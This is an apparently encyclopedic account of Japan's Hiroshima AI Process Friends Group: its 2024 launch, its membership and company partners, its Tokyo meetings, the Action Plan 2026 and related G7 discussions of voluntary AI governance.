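# The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group: Japan's effort to spread the G7's AI principles beyond the G7

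## From the G7's 2023 code to the launch in Paris in May 2024

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group is a voluntary group of governments that support the principles and code of conduct for advanced artificial intelligence that the G7 agreed in 2023. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Kishida Fumio, then Japan's prime minister, announced the group in Paris on 2 May 2024, when it had 49 members. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, gives the membership as 66 in March 2026. By August 2026 the group had 70 members, made up of 69 countries and the European Union. The ministry organises the group's meetings and publishes its membership.

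The G7 wrote its code for companies and other organisations that build AI. A government that joins the Friends Group therefore supports a text written for others, and the group's long membership list doesn't make clear what that support commits it to.

### The Hiroshima AI Process of 2023

Kishida hosted the G7 summit in Hiroshima, his home constituency, in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. *G7, Generative AI and the ‘Hiroshima AI process’* (Yao, 2023) quotes the leaders' communiqué on the need to "immediately take stock of the opportunities and challenges of generative AI", meaning systems that produce text, images and other content on request. The leaders set up the Hiroshima AI Process to do this. Its agenda covered governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation spread by foreign agents, and responsible use. It was to have help from the Organisation for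 Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries, and the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI (GPAI).

Digital ministers had interim results by September. On 30 October the G7 leaders told them to finish a "Comprehensive Policy Framework" by the end of the year and to draw up a work plan for afterwards (G7, 2023). The ministers delivered both in December, and the leaders endorsed them the same month. In *ICT国際戦略の推進* (2026), a chapter of its yearly white paper, the ministry describes the framework as the first international policy framework for the development and use of advanced AI.

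The G7's framework has four parts. The first is an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, which gave the seven governments a shared starting point. The second is the Guiding Principles, which have one version for organisations that develop advanced systems and another for every "AI actor", a term that also covers those who deploy or use AI. The third is the Code of Conduct, which is only for developers. The fourth is a set of joint projects, including research on countering disinformation.

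*Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American non-profit, counts 11 actions in the Code. They largely overlap with the Guiding Principles, which the ministry condenses in *国際動向報告（広島AIプロセス等）* (2025), a set of slides for a Japanese panel on AI governance. Before releasing a system, a developer should identify, assess and reduce its risks. After release, it should keep looking for vulnerabilities and incidents and deal with those it finds. It should tell others about the system's capabilities and limits. It should also develop and adopt technical means of showing where content came from, such as labels or watermarks, so that people can recognise machine-made content. Other items concern security, the protection of personal data and intellectual property, and the disclosure of a developer's policies for managing risk.

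The Code is voluntary, and the G7 attached no penalty for developers who ignore it or who promise to follow it and then don't. Developers decide for themselves how much testing is enough and how much remaining risk is too much. The G7 later added the Reporting Framework, an OECD questionnaire through which organisations publish their own accounts of how they apply the Code.

### Why Japan wanted backing outside the G7

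The G7's code was voluntary, so its reach depended on who chose to use it, and Kishida was already seeking support beyond the G7 before the text was finished. In October 2023 Japan hosted the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting on internet policy, in Kyoto. More than 6,000 people attended in person, and about 10,000 took part including those online. Kishida told a special session on AI that Japan would lead in making international rules so that the whole world, including the Global South, could use safe and trustworthy generative AI for economic growth and better living conditions. The Global South here means the developing and emerging economies of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. According to the ministry, panellists from outside the G7 voiced support for the Hiroshima AI Process, though this is the host's account of its own event.

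In a statement at the end of October, the G7 leaders directed ministers to consult governments, academics, civil society and companies beyond their own economies, and mentioned developing and emerging economies in particular. A work plan in December set out the G7's next steps, and Italy, which took over the presidency in January 2024, promised to continue the work. When the G7's industry, technology and digital ministers met in northern Italy on 14 and 15 March, they agreed to spread the Guiding Principles and to discuss how to check whether developers were keeping to the Code, as Jiji Press reported in *G7、「広島プロセス」推進 半導体確保へ作業部会* (2024). The discussions about checking led to the Reporting Framework, and Japan came up with the Friends Group to spread the principles.

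Kishida gave his reasons in Paris, in *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event* (Kishida, 2024). He argued that AI affects humanity at large, so it matters that "many countries share a common understanding on its use and development". He called international governance an urgent need. The only danger he named was disinformation; he did not mention weapons or loss of control over AI systems. Content made with generative AI crosses borders easily, so rules that apply only in the G7 countries do little about false videos made elsewhere.

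Japan also had a national interest, and its government has since become quite open about it. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs writes in *AI Diplomacy*, a page covering events as recent as April 2026, that AI "now directly influences national power", and it presents cooperation on governance alongside the worldwide expansion of Japan's AI business. That later statement can't prove what motivated Kishida in 2024, but David Boling, an analyst at the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, read the launch in a similar way at the time. He told GZERO Media, for *Japan confronts the dark side of AI*, that the Hiroshima process was a rather incremental attempt at global regulation and showed Japan's wish to influence how other countries regulate AI.

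Other governments also wanted international agreement on AI. On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly had adopted by consensus a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, with 123 co-sponsors, including China and Kenya. Japan had a narrower aim for the Friends Group, which was to gather support for the texts that the G7 had written.

The OECD's yearly ministerial council, which met in Paris on 2 and 3 May 2024, gave Japan the occasion for the launch. Japan chaired the council for the first time in a decade, in the year it marked 60 years of OECD membership. AI was already on the main agenda because the OECD was revising its 2019 AI Principles. Japan had called for international guidelines on AI at a G7 meeting in Takamatsu in 2016, and the OECD's work on the subject grew from there, according to the ministry's *Results of the Meeting of the OECD Council at Ministerial Level* (2024).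 Matsumoto Takeaki, the minister for internal affairs and communications, chaired the session on the revision, which followed the results of the Hiroshima AI Process. He spoke there of "interoperability", meaning that the rules of different countries should fit together well enough for people everywhere to benefit from AI.

Japan was therefore chairing a meeting of ministers from dozens of governments, and the OECD's members were about to approve principles revised in line with the Hiroshima AI Process. Declaring support for the process itself was a small further step for them, and 36 of the 38 members were among the founders of the Friends Group. But the OECD's members are mostly rich countries, which made it an odd place from which to reach the Global South. Kishida addressed this in his main speech to the council, saying that Japan would act as a bridge between the OECD and Asia and would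 help more countries from Southeast Asia, Latin America and elsewhere to join the organisation, as Nordot (2024) reported.

### The launch on 2 May 2024

Kishida launched the group at a side event of the council meeting. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024), the event, titled "Towards Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI: Promoting Inclusive AI Governance", began at 10:55 a.m. and lasted about 20 minutes. After a video about the Hiroshima AI Process, Kishida spoke about what AI might do for health care and climate change, and then about what he called its dark side. He announced that the Friends Group was starting that day with 49 "countries and regions", the region being the European Union.

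Kishida then said that the members, together with Japan, would "work to implement the International Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct" in response to the risks of generative AI, and would promote cooperation so that people worldwide could benefit from safe AI. He set no date or measure of success. He was more specific about Japan's own plans. Japan would open a GPAI centre in Tokyo to support experts' projects, including technology demonstrations, and would back the practical use of tools that verify who originated a piece of content.

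Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, praised Japan's work and said that governments now had to put both the Hiroshima AI Process and the revised OECD principles into practice. He promised that the OECD would keep contributing, and it later came to run the Reporting Framework. Alejandro Encinas Nájera, Mexico's undersecretary of foreign trade, and Grace Fu, Singapore's minister for the environment and for trade relations, also spoke on behalf of two of the new members. Both welcomed the initiative and said they were willing to take an active part. OECD council meetings draw economic and trade officials, so the people who spoke for the first members were not those who wrote AI policy at home.

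Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, joined by video link. He stressed the importance of the Guiding Principles and the Code among efforts at global AI governance, thanked Kishida for his leadership, and hoped that the Friends Group would go further with the participation of the Global South. His public praise for the Code was useful to Japan because OpenAI is the best-known AI developer and the kind of organisation the Code is meant for. But the fullest accounts of the event, which are the summaries by the foreign ministry and the ministry of internal affairs, record no new commitment by OpenAI.

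Twenty minutes was too short for negotiations, so the 49 countries and regions must have agreed beforehand. Neither ministry explains how Japan approached them, what it asked, or whether any others declined. Reporters had little information. Newsday (2024) described a framework for the "regulation and use" of generative AI to which 49 countries and regions had "signed up", and noted that Kishida had named none of them, though the foreign ministry's summary lists them all. GZERO Media found the details "a bit lacking".

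### What a government takes on by joining

A member declares that it supports "the spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process". Kishida used that phrase in Paris, and Japan's ministries have repeated it since, including on the membership page, *Supporters*. The loose wording may be useful, because a government can support the spirit of a code while disliking some of its clauses.

No public founding document can be found, whether a charter, a joint declaration or terms of reference. It is unclear whether the founders signed a paper, sent a letter or simply told Japan they would join, and press reports of countries "signing up" may well have been figurative. The nearest thing to a common text came almost two years later, when the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) announced an Action Plan, and there too the group describes itself as a voluntary framework.

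Unlike an AI treaty adopted the same month, the Friends Group is far from binding law. On 17 May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, adopted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which 57 countries and the European Union had negotiated line by line. It opened for signature that September, and Japan signed in February 2025. It takes effect once five states have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. A conference of the parties then has to adopt its own rules. The Friends Group has none of these steps, which is a large part of why Japan could start it with 49 members in a morning.

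The only possible duty for members is in Kishida's sentence about implementing the Guiding Principles and the Code, and it is hard to say what would count as a government failing to do that. Governments mostly don't develop advanced AI systems, but they can write the G7's ideas into guidance for their own companies. Japan has done something similar. It issued AI guidelines for business in April 2024 and revised them in March 2026, partly in light of the Hiroshima discussions. Governments can also change nothing. In explaining Australia's membership to the public, the country's Department of Industry, Science and Resources calls the framework "a voluntary set of principles" and says it is consistent with existing Australian policy and with other global principles the country already supports. On that reading, joining required no new law or programme. The department said it hoped the group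 would bring more voices from the Indo-Pacific into the discussion.

The ministry's description of the group's work in its December 2025 slides is closer to Australia's modest version than to Kishida's. Members exchange information about their AI policies and industries, share what they know about the Hiroshima AI Process, and talk with companies and academics. They meet regularly online and, since 2025, in person about once a year.

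Japan has published no membership fee, no voting rule and no procedure for leaving or for expelling a member. It has been explicit about money only for the Partners' Community, the companies and other bodies that have volunteered since February 2025 to support the group. The ministry's short slide deck *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* (March 2025) states that the Partners' Community carries no obligations, financial or otherwise. Japan has not said the same about governments, but they would probably not have to pay either, since companies don't.

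No one has announced a separate secretariat. In practice, the ministry keeps the list, runs the website and calls the meetings, and its Office of AI Policy is the contact for enquiries. Iida, a special negotiator at the ministry, chaired the first in-person meeting, in February 2025. The public record does not show whether Japan holds the chair permanently or whether anyone decided that it should hold it.

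The Friends Group launched in May 2024. The slides that identify Iida as chair mistakenly give the date as May 2023, which is when the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process. The ministry's slides of December 2025 reuse the same sentence with the correct year.

A government could join quickly because it had no treaty to ratify and no dues to budget for. Kenya joined twelve days after the Paris event, according to the ministry's *News & Updates*.

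## The first Tokyo meeting and the opening to companies, 2024 to early 2026

The group grew quickly at first and had 53 countries and regions on 30 June 2024, two months after the launch, according to Iida Yoichi's *Japan's AI Strategy* (2024). Much less is on record about what the members did together in that time. The ministry wrote in December 2025 that they had exchanged information regularly since May 2024, and Iida's slides of November 2025 describe meetings held online, in person or both at once. Neither source gives a date for an online meeting. The ministry's news log for 2024 records new members and G7 decisions but no Friends Group meeting. Officials may have held video calls without announcing them. The first exchange with a known date is the Tokyo meeting of February 2025, almost ten months after the Paris launch.

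The G7 finished the Reporting Framework in December 2024, and the OECD opened it on 7 February 2025. This gave Japan something new to promote when the Friends Group met three weeks later.

### The meeting of 27 and 28 February 2025

About 40 countries and regions, out of 55 members at the time, sent senior officials to the Hotel New Otani in Tokyo. Most were directors-general, who rank below ministers but run policy from day to day. The ministry's accounts don't identify the roughly one quarter of members that didn't attend. Iida chaired the meeting and still held the title of chair that November, when he was an adviser to the ministry and also chaired the OECD's digital policy committee.

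The ministry gave three purposes for the meeting. It wanted to build closer ties with countries beyond the G7, especially developing ones, and to teach their officials about AI policy and the Hiroshima AI Process. It also wanted more developers in each country to use the Reporting Framework, because a voluntary code has little effect if nobody can see who follows it.

Ishiba Shigeru, who had succeeded Kishida as prime minister, opened the meeting with a video message about the need for international cooperation. Matsuo Yutaka, a University of Tokyo professor who chaired the government's AI Strategy Council, gave the keynote. The OECD, the World Bank and the Japan International Cooperation Agency (JICA), Japan's aid agency, gave presentations. Participants also visited the electronics company NEC and the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a state research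 institute.

On the second day members presented their own AI policies and discussed what they expected of global governance. The ministry's *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* mentions a "lively exchange of views" but doesn't summarise any country's policy, so it doesn't show whether governments were using the G7's texts at home.

Participants reaffirmed the importance of international cooperation through the group and, by the ministry's account, strongly supported Japan's leadership. They also hoped that more companies would report, according to NICT's *Closing Keynote Speech at the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting* (2025). The published accounts record no target for new members and no promise by any government to write the Code into its own guidance or law. Harayama Yuko, who heads the GPAI centre that Kishida had promised for Tokyo, told the closing session that the group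 differed from the many other international frameworks because involvement was voluntary and had no legal force.

Ikuina Akiko, a parliamentary vice-minister, also spoke at the close. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs IKUINA Akiko attended the closing ceremony* (2025) reports that Ikuina described the process as moving from the formation of global governance to its implementation. Developers would do most of that implementation, and the only new body to come out of the meeting was for companies.

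### The Partners' Community

The Partners' Community is open to AI companies, public bodies and international organisations that support the spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process, the same loose test that governments meet. The ministry wants partners to help member governments understand and apply the process, and to encourage developers to report. In practice, partners attend Friends Group meetings and supply governments with information. By November 2025, Iida was also describing joint projects with member governments as part of their role. Partners take on no duties and pay no fees.

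Sixteen organisations joined at the start. Half were Japanese: JICA and the companies Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. Five were American companies: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The other three were the OECD, the World Bank and SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on managing AI risks.

Ten more had joined by late October, according to the ministry's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025). They included Anthropic, Adobe, the World Economic Forum, the United Nations Development Programme and a South African company, Impact AI. In November the total reached 30. The newcomers included Hitachi but also Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, so the number of partners is a poor guide to the number of AI developers. The ministry counted 36 in mid-February 2026, after IBM, the Indian technology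 company Infosys and the Canadian research institute Mila had joined, and its *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) gives 38 for March. By October 2026 there were 52, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). The two latest were Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and the Japanese company AI Assurance.

Several partners are developers to whom the Code applies. Of the first 20 organisations to use the Reporting Framework, Iida's slides classify ten as AI developers. All of these except AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, had joined the Community by the end of November 2025.

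Many member governments have no advanced AI developer at home, so the Community helps by putting their officials in touch with people who test and release such systems. The ministry's summary of the Action Plan 2026, *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, lists Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the partners due to share what they know about AI governance and transparency. The Community also lets the ministry press companies directly to report on themselves. All twelve founding companies had published reports by November 2025. But eleven of them did so that April, less than two months after the Tokyo meeting, so they had probably begun the work before they became partners, and it is hard to credit the Community with those reports.

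But the companies are also teaching governments how to understand rules that apply to the companies themselves, and their interests differ from those of a government that wants to check on them. Ema's research group at the University of Tokyo interviewed eleven companies that had reported, all of them founding partners. According to Iida's summary of the interviews, the companies complained about vague terms, the effort of gathering information and the difficulty of persuading senior managers that a report was worth making, partly because so few people had heard of the process. They also worried that readers would rank them or use the reports against them. The research group recommended that readers give companies credit for reporting and avoid rankings. That may well bring in more companies, but it would also discourage the comparisons an official would need to tell a careful developer from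 a careless one.

Partners can also gain in reputation. Infosys tells its customers that it was invited to take part in the Hiroshima AI Process "in recognition of its strong Responsible AI governance capabilities". The Community's published rules, however, contain no test of a company's governance.

Critics of the voluntary approach have also joined. CAIDP became a partner in 2025, and in June of that year it told the G7 that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". It asked for enforceable laws, including an obligation to shut down AI systems that evade human control. In its December 2025 slides, the ministry labelled only two of the 30 partners, CAIDP and SaferAI, as non-profits.

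### The G7's treatment of the group in 2025

Canada held the G7 presidency in 2025, and Japan asked it to keep the Hiroshima AI Process going. Japan's priorities were wider use of the Reporting Framework and more members for the Friends Group. After the AI Action Summit in Paris that February, the ministry noted its impression that governments' focus had moved from safety to "opportunity", meaning innovation, research and investment.

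The G7 leaders' summit at Kananaskis in June followed the same trend. The leaders' statement on AI was mostly about getting governments and small businesses to adopt the technology. They planned to use the results of the Hiroshima AI Process to build trust among those businesses and their customers. The statement mentions the Friends Group once, in a list of six initiatives through which the G7 would coordinate its help for emerging and developing economies. The list also includes the AI Hub for Sustainable Development and FAIR Forward.

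This recognition was useful to Japan because the leaders of all seven countries had now accepted the group as a channel to the Global South. But they gave it no money or task, and the accompanying promise was about access to AI: infrastructure, skills and locally led projects. A government that joined for that access might have little interest in how OpenAI or Google tests its models.

Six months later, the G7's industry, digital and technology ministers met in Montréal. In their declaration (G7, 2025), they recognised that the Reporting Framework supports users' trust and encouraged the OECD to explain the published reports to readers, but they did not mention the Friends Group. The declaration therefore covered only the first of Japan's two priorities.

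### Bangkok, Paris and New Delhi

Much of Japan's practical work with developing countries in 2025 went through the OECD. On 6 August, officials and AI experts from Southeast Asia met at the Japanese ambassador's residence in Bangkok to help shape the OECD's AI Policy Toolkit, a guide for governments that want to apply the OECD's AI Principles. Costa Rica led the project and Japan supported it. The toolkit was to include a collection of policies that had worked elsewhere and a self-assessment that governments could use to find gaps in their own policies.

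The OECD counted twenty senior policymakers and experts from the region. *Director-General of International Economic Affairs Department presides over the First Workshop* (2025), from Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives a total of more than 30, including people from Japan and the OECD. In small groups, participants described problems that the G7's Code hardly touches. Good data in local languages was scarce, countries relied on foreign suppliers for computing power, and officials found it difficult to design research funding when the technology changed faster than their policy cycles. Thailand had a further reason to take part because it was applying to join the OECD, and its representative thanked Japan for supporting the application.

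In the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Co-creation Workshop on the OECD AI Policy Toolkit* (2025), the Japanese diplomat Hayashi Makoto calls this approach "co-creation", meaning that Southeast Asian views should inform the OECD's work from the start. The Friends Group, by contrast, started from finished texts. Neither the OECD nor either foreign ministry mentions the group in its account of the day, so the workshop can't count as one of the group's own activities. It did offer the kind of training that Japan had promised in February, and the group's Action Plan 2026 later included a workshop on both the toolkit and the Reporting Framework, organised by the OECD and the Japanese and Thai foreign ministries. The OECD released the first version of the toolkit in June 2026.

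GPAI's members and the OECD's working party on AI governance met at the OECD's headquarters in Paris that November. Teramura Yukio, the ministry's special negotiator, presented the Friends Group's work and asked governments to attend a second meeting in Tokyo the following March, according to the ministry. Teramura also asked the OECD to consider small companies when revising the Reporting Framework and to present the reports in a way that suited their readers. Harayama attended too, and NICT's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025) describes updates there from the GPAI centres in Tokyo, Paris and Montréal. These meetings were a convenient place for Japan to recruit because many of the same officials deal with GPAI, the OECD and the Friends Group.

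Two partners, Infosys and Microsoft, took a more active part at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where they hosted a 55-minute public discussion with the OECD and the ministry on 17 February 2026. The OECD listed it as "Advancing AI transparency in practice". Infosys had only recently joined the Community and published its first report. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, speakers considered how common reporting, independent assurance and joint testing by governments and companies could complement national policies. Common reporting is directly useful to a company that works in many countries, since one report that several governments accept is cheaper than a separate one for each. The OECD's summary records no new commitment by a government or a company.

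## The Action Plan of March 2026 and what followed it

Fewer governments attended the Friends Group's second in-person meeting than its first, although the group had grown. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 34 of the 66 members, Japan included, at the Hotel New Otani in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026. About 40 of 55 had attended in February 2025, so attendance fell from almost three quarters of the membership to about half. The ministry gives no reason for the drop, but the meeting began on a Sunday, less than a month after the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, and a second long trip may have been too much for some officials.

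The visitors were more senior this time. Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae had announced in a video message to the New Delhi summit that Japan would host a ministerial meeting on the use of AI, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March* (2026). Nine countries took part at what the ministry calls ministerial level: Japan, Cambodia, Finland, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Norway, Peru and Switzerland. Norway's speaker, Marte Ingul, was a state secretary, so the count seems to include deputies. Four of the nine are in Southeast Asia, and Japan was the only G7 country to take part at that level.

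The OECD and the World Bank co-hosted the meeting, and Brazil sent an observer. Thirty-two of the 38 partner organisations attended, almost as many as the group's members. The ministry put the total at 190 participants.

Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, and Cambodia's minister of post and telecommunications, Chea Vandeth, gave the keynotes. Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications (2026) reports that Chea spoke about the country's experience with AI and named transparency, fairness and human-centricity as guiding principles. Chea also used the trip for business with Japan, meeting Hayashi Yoshimasa, Japan's minister for internal affairs and communications, to discuss cybersecurity, digital infrastructure, training and a memorandum from January. The Cambodian account mentions neither the Code of Conduct nor the Reporting Framework.

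On the second day, participants split into four rooms and spent about three hours discussing AI governance and "social deployment", the group's phrase for putting AI to practical use. The two days of discussions probably changed little in the Action Plan 2026, although the ministry says the plan came out of them. Officials wrote the ministry's one-page overview of the plan before the closing ceremony, and it already lists the organisations leading each project.

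### Who leads the projects

The plan covers the year to March 2027, and everything in it is voluntary. It lists seven lines of work under two headings, one for governance and one for deployment.

| Line of work | Member governments leading | Other leaders |
|---|---|---|
| **AI governance** | | |
| Workshops on the OECD's AI Principles and the Reporting Framework | Japan, Thailand | 1 |
| Seminars on governance and transparency | Japan, Egypt, Singapore | 10 |
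| Information on websites | None | 10 |
| Studies of how different frameworks fit together | Japan, Singapore | 1 |
| **Use of AI in society** | | |
| Sharing examples of AI use and related policies | Japan | 11 |
| AI Academy courses | Japan | 1 |
| Programmes for young AI talent | Japan (through JICA) | 3 |

The Friends Group's plan lists 26 organisations as leaders, many of them more than once. Only five are ministries or agencies of member governments. Two of these are Japanese, the ministry and the aid agency JICA. The others are Egypt's communications ministry, Thailand's foreign ministry and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Eleven leaders are companies. The rest are international bodies, non-profits, industry and professional associations, and Fayston Preparatory School.

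Only four governments therefore lead a project, and the 62 members without one include every G7 member except Japan. Britain has a smaller role, as its foreign ministry is to co-host Thailand's workshop. Japan's ministry has a leading role in five of the seven lines of work, and no other government leads anything under the second heading. The plan is mostly a programme that Japan and its partners offer to the other members, who can benefit from a seminar without organising it. No government promises in the plan to put the Code into its own guidance or law.

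The measures under the second heading are more useful to a country with no advanced AI developer of its own. The most concrete is the AI Academy, which the World Bank announced on the first day of the meeting. The Academy is to hold courses in Japan for Friends Group members on skills, infrastructure, "small AI" and applications in several languages. Small AI usually means systems that run on modest equipment. These subjects are close to the difficulties Southeast Asian officials described in Bangkok the year before. A government could want a place on a course without caring much about how developers apply the Code. The plan gives no start date, budget or number of places.

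Japan has its own reasons for the emphasis on deployment. In closing the meeting, Shimada Tomoaki, a parliamentary vice-minister, called AI a pillar of Japan's growth strategy and said that Japan wanted to build AI "ecosystems" suited to each country, including those of the Global South (summarized in Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs SHIMADA's attendance at the closing ceremony*, 2026).

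### What the organisations promised

An annex to the plan has 20 entries in which organisations describe their contributions. About five propose new work with others, eight describe new or expanded work by one organisation, and seven mostly describe what a company or association already does. This grouping is a matter of judgement. Salesforce, for example, promises an updated report and a new web page, but most of its entry covers existing courses and policies.

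Thailand's entry describes one of the clearest joint projects. Its foreign ministry plans to co-host a second workshop on the OECD's AI Policy Toolkit with the OECD and the British and Japanese foreign ministries. Officials discussed the toolkit, a guide for governments, in Bangkok in August 2025. At the second workshop, Southeast Asian participants are to test a prototype.

Adobe proposes a seminar with companies such as Sony, Nikon, Canon and Microsoft on Content Credentials, a method of attaching information about a file's origin to the file itself. The seminar would show one way to follow the Code's advice on labelling AI-generated content.

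The Asian Productivity Organization (APO), an intergovernmental body, has a broader programme of podcasts, panel discussions, student internships and a summit in Tokyo with the United Nations University. The network of GPAI centres in Canada, France and Japan wants to help set up student communities in the Global South.

Among the organisations working alone, SaferAI, the French non-profit, plans a workshop on risk modelling for large-scale harm from frontier AI, the most advanced systems. Risk modellers try to work out how a system could lead to harm and how likely and severe that harm would be. The Code leaves developers to decide how much risk is acceptable, and that decision is hard to explain or check without a risk model. No other event in the annex is specifically about such large-scale risks.

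NTT, the Japanese telecommunications group, offers to explain how it applies AI rules across nearly 1,000 companies. JICA plans to expand an online course that it ran for the Global South in 2025. The United Nations Development Programme, which gives by far the largest figures, intends to help more than 20 countries with AI strategy in 2026 and to mobilise $10 billion by 2035. Its entry does not connect that money to the Friends Group, so it would be wrong to count it as money the group has raised.

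Other entries contain the kind of general material that companies put on their own websites. Autodesk, which makes design software, reports that it has published more than 40 "transparency cards" about AI features in its products. Anthropic lists its Transparency Hub, its research on AI adoption and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages risks from its models. Google's entry is a single sentence about its documentation and its commitment to using AI to address social problems, and it names no event, date or partner. Officials may find it useful to have this material in one place, but it is weak evidence of the Friends Group's influence because the companies were doing the work anyway.

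### Comparing the Code with Southeast Asia's guide

Singapore's contribution is the clearest example of how the group could bring the G7's text to another region. IMDA and Japan's ministry plan to help map the Code against the expanded AI governance guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a bloc of 11 countries. The mapping is part of a wider collaboration between Japan and ASEAN under an AI governance working group that Singapore chairs.

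Japan had prepared for the Action Plan two months earlier, when its digital minister met those of the ASEAN countries in Hanoi on 15 January 2026. The ministers adopted a joint statement on safe, secure and trustworthy AI and approved a work plan for the year, both of which Japan had proposed. The ministry says it considered ASEAN's digital goals and Japanese companies' expansion into foreign markets when it drew up the work plan.

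A mapping of this kind compares two documents item by item. For each of the Code's 11 actions, such as watching for vulnerabilities after release, the people doing the mapping look for passages in the ASEAN guide about the same practice. They then record whether the guide covers the action fully, partly or not at all, or goes further. They also have to check the guide against the Code, because the guide may contain advice with no equivalent in the Code. Finally, they have to note whom each passage is for, since the Code is only for developers.

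A Malaysian developer might already keep records of its safety tests and label its generated images because it follows the ASEAN guide. With a finished mapping between the guide and the Code, its staff could see which of the Code's actions those records already cover and what else they would need to do, which might include sharing information about incidents with other developers. The company could then reuse most of its paperwork in a report to the OECD. A foreign developer that has already reported to the OECD could likewise reuse that report when a customer in Jakarta or Bangkok asks about the ASEAN guide.

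With the mapping, a regulator in Thailand could check whether a foreign company follows ASEAN's advice by reading the company's existing report and asking only about what it doesn't cover. Governments could also use the mapping to decide which differences to keep when they revise their own guidance.

The approach also has a diplomatic advantage for Japan. It is easier to ask ASEAN governments to move closer to the G7 while keeping their own guide than to ask them to adopt a text they had no part in writing. But companies can behave very differently under two documents with closely matching wording. "Test the system before release" may mean an afternoon's work at one company and several months' work at another. A mapping can't reveal that difference, and it doesn't make either document binding.

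The plan includes two similar projects. Fayston Preparatory School intends to compare the Reporting Framework with the rules that schools and accreditation bodies use, and to write a working paper. Singapore also wants to lead a session on the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It would invite the group's members and partners to suggest real cases for its own framework on agents.

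### Projects delivered and projects due

By December 2026 the plan had run for almost nine of its twelve months. One of its modest projects was CAIDP's offer to build a resource page about the Hiroshima AI Process, and a page that fits this description was online with figures from early May. It has a timeline, links to the main G7 documents, a partial list of partners and CAIDP's call for the G7 to turn its voluntary principles into enforceable law.

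The OECD advanced two projects connected with the plan. It had opened a pilot of the revised Reporting Framework at the Tokyo meeting, and reports under the new version were public by October. It released the first version of its AI Policy Toolkit in June. Both projects began before the Action Plan, which limits how much credit the plan deserves for them.

Several other dates had passed. SaferAI had scheduled its risk-modelling workshop for the first half of 2026 and the APO its summit for October or November, while Adobe's seminar was due in the second half of the year. The plan gives no dates for Thailand's workshop, the ASEAN mapping or the AI Academy. The scheduled dates don't show that the events took place, and the toolkit's release doesn't show that Southeast Asian officials tested it at a second workshop.

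The plan makes this kind of checking difficult. It sets no targets for attendance or use and includes no request for the leaders to report back to the group. Members agreed only to share the plan in "the coming international discussions". Anyone who wants to know what became of a project has to follow the organisation that promised it. A short public progress report in March 2027, with dates, participants and published results, would require little of the ministry and make the next plan more credible.

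### The G7's use of the group in 2026

France held the G7 presidency in 2026. The G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris on 29 May gave the Friends Group more recognition than the Montréal meeting had five months earlier. Horiuchi Noriko, Japan's state minister for internal affairs and communications, asked the G7 to extend the group further into the developing world. Horiuchi also wanted more small companies to use the Reporting Framework, according to the ministry's *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026).

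The G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' *G7 Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026) uses one sentence to welcome the group's initiatives, its new members from developing countries and the Action Plan. It gives stronger praise to the revised Reporting Framework, which the ministers recognise as "a key multi-stakeholder platform" for bringing approaches to AI risk closer together. The Japanese ministry's summary applies that praise to the Hiroshima AI Process as a whole, which slightly overstates what the ministers said.

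The ministers also planned new discussions on how to compare methods of assessing AI risk, with the OECD and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science as participants. They didn't give the Friends Group a part in that work, although many of its members will have to judge foreign companies' risk assessments.

By the autumn the G7 was considering closer coordination on the most advanced AI systems. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said on 22 September that he had talked with G7 counterparts about setting up an international organisation for AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). The digital ministers met online on 20 October.

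春夏冬, drawing on the Japanese ministry's documents, describes a chair's statement that covers a much wider range of dangers than the disinformation Kishida had spoken of in 2024. These include cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control over AI. The ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before release. The statement calls for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. It also raises the option of a dedicated high-level group to connect the G7's work on digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs, but the ministers did not decide whether to create one.

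Fujii Hisayuki, who represented Japan, offered three contributions. Japan would work with the other G7 members and the OECD on risk assessment and information sharing, use the Friends Group to spread the G7's values around the world, and build trustworthy AI "ecosystems" with like-minded countries and the Global South.

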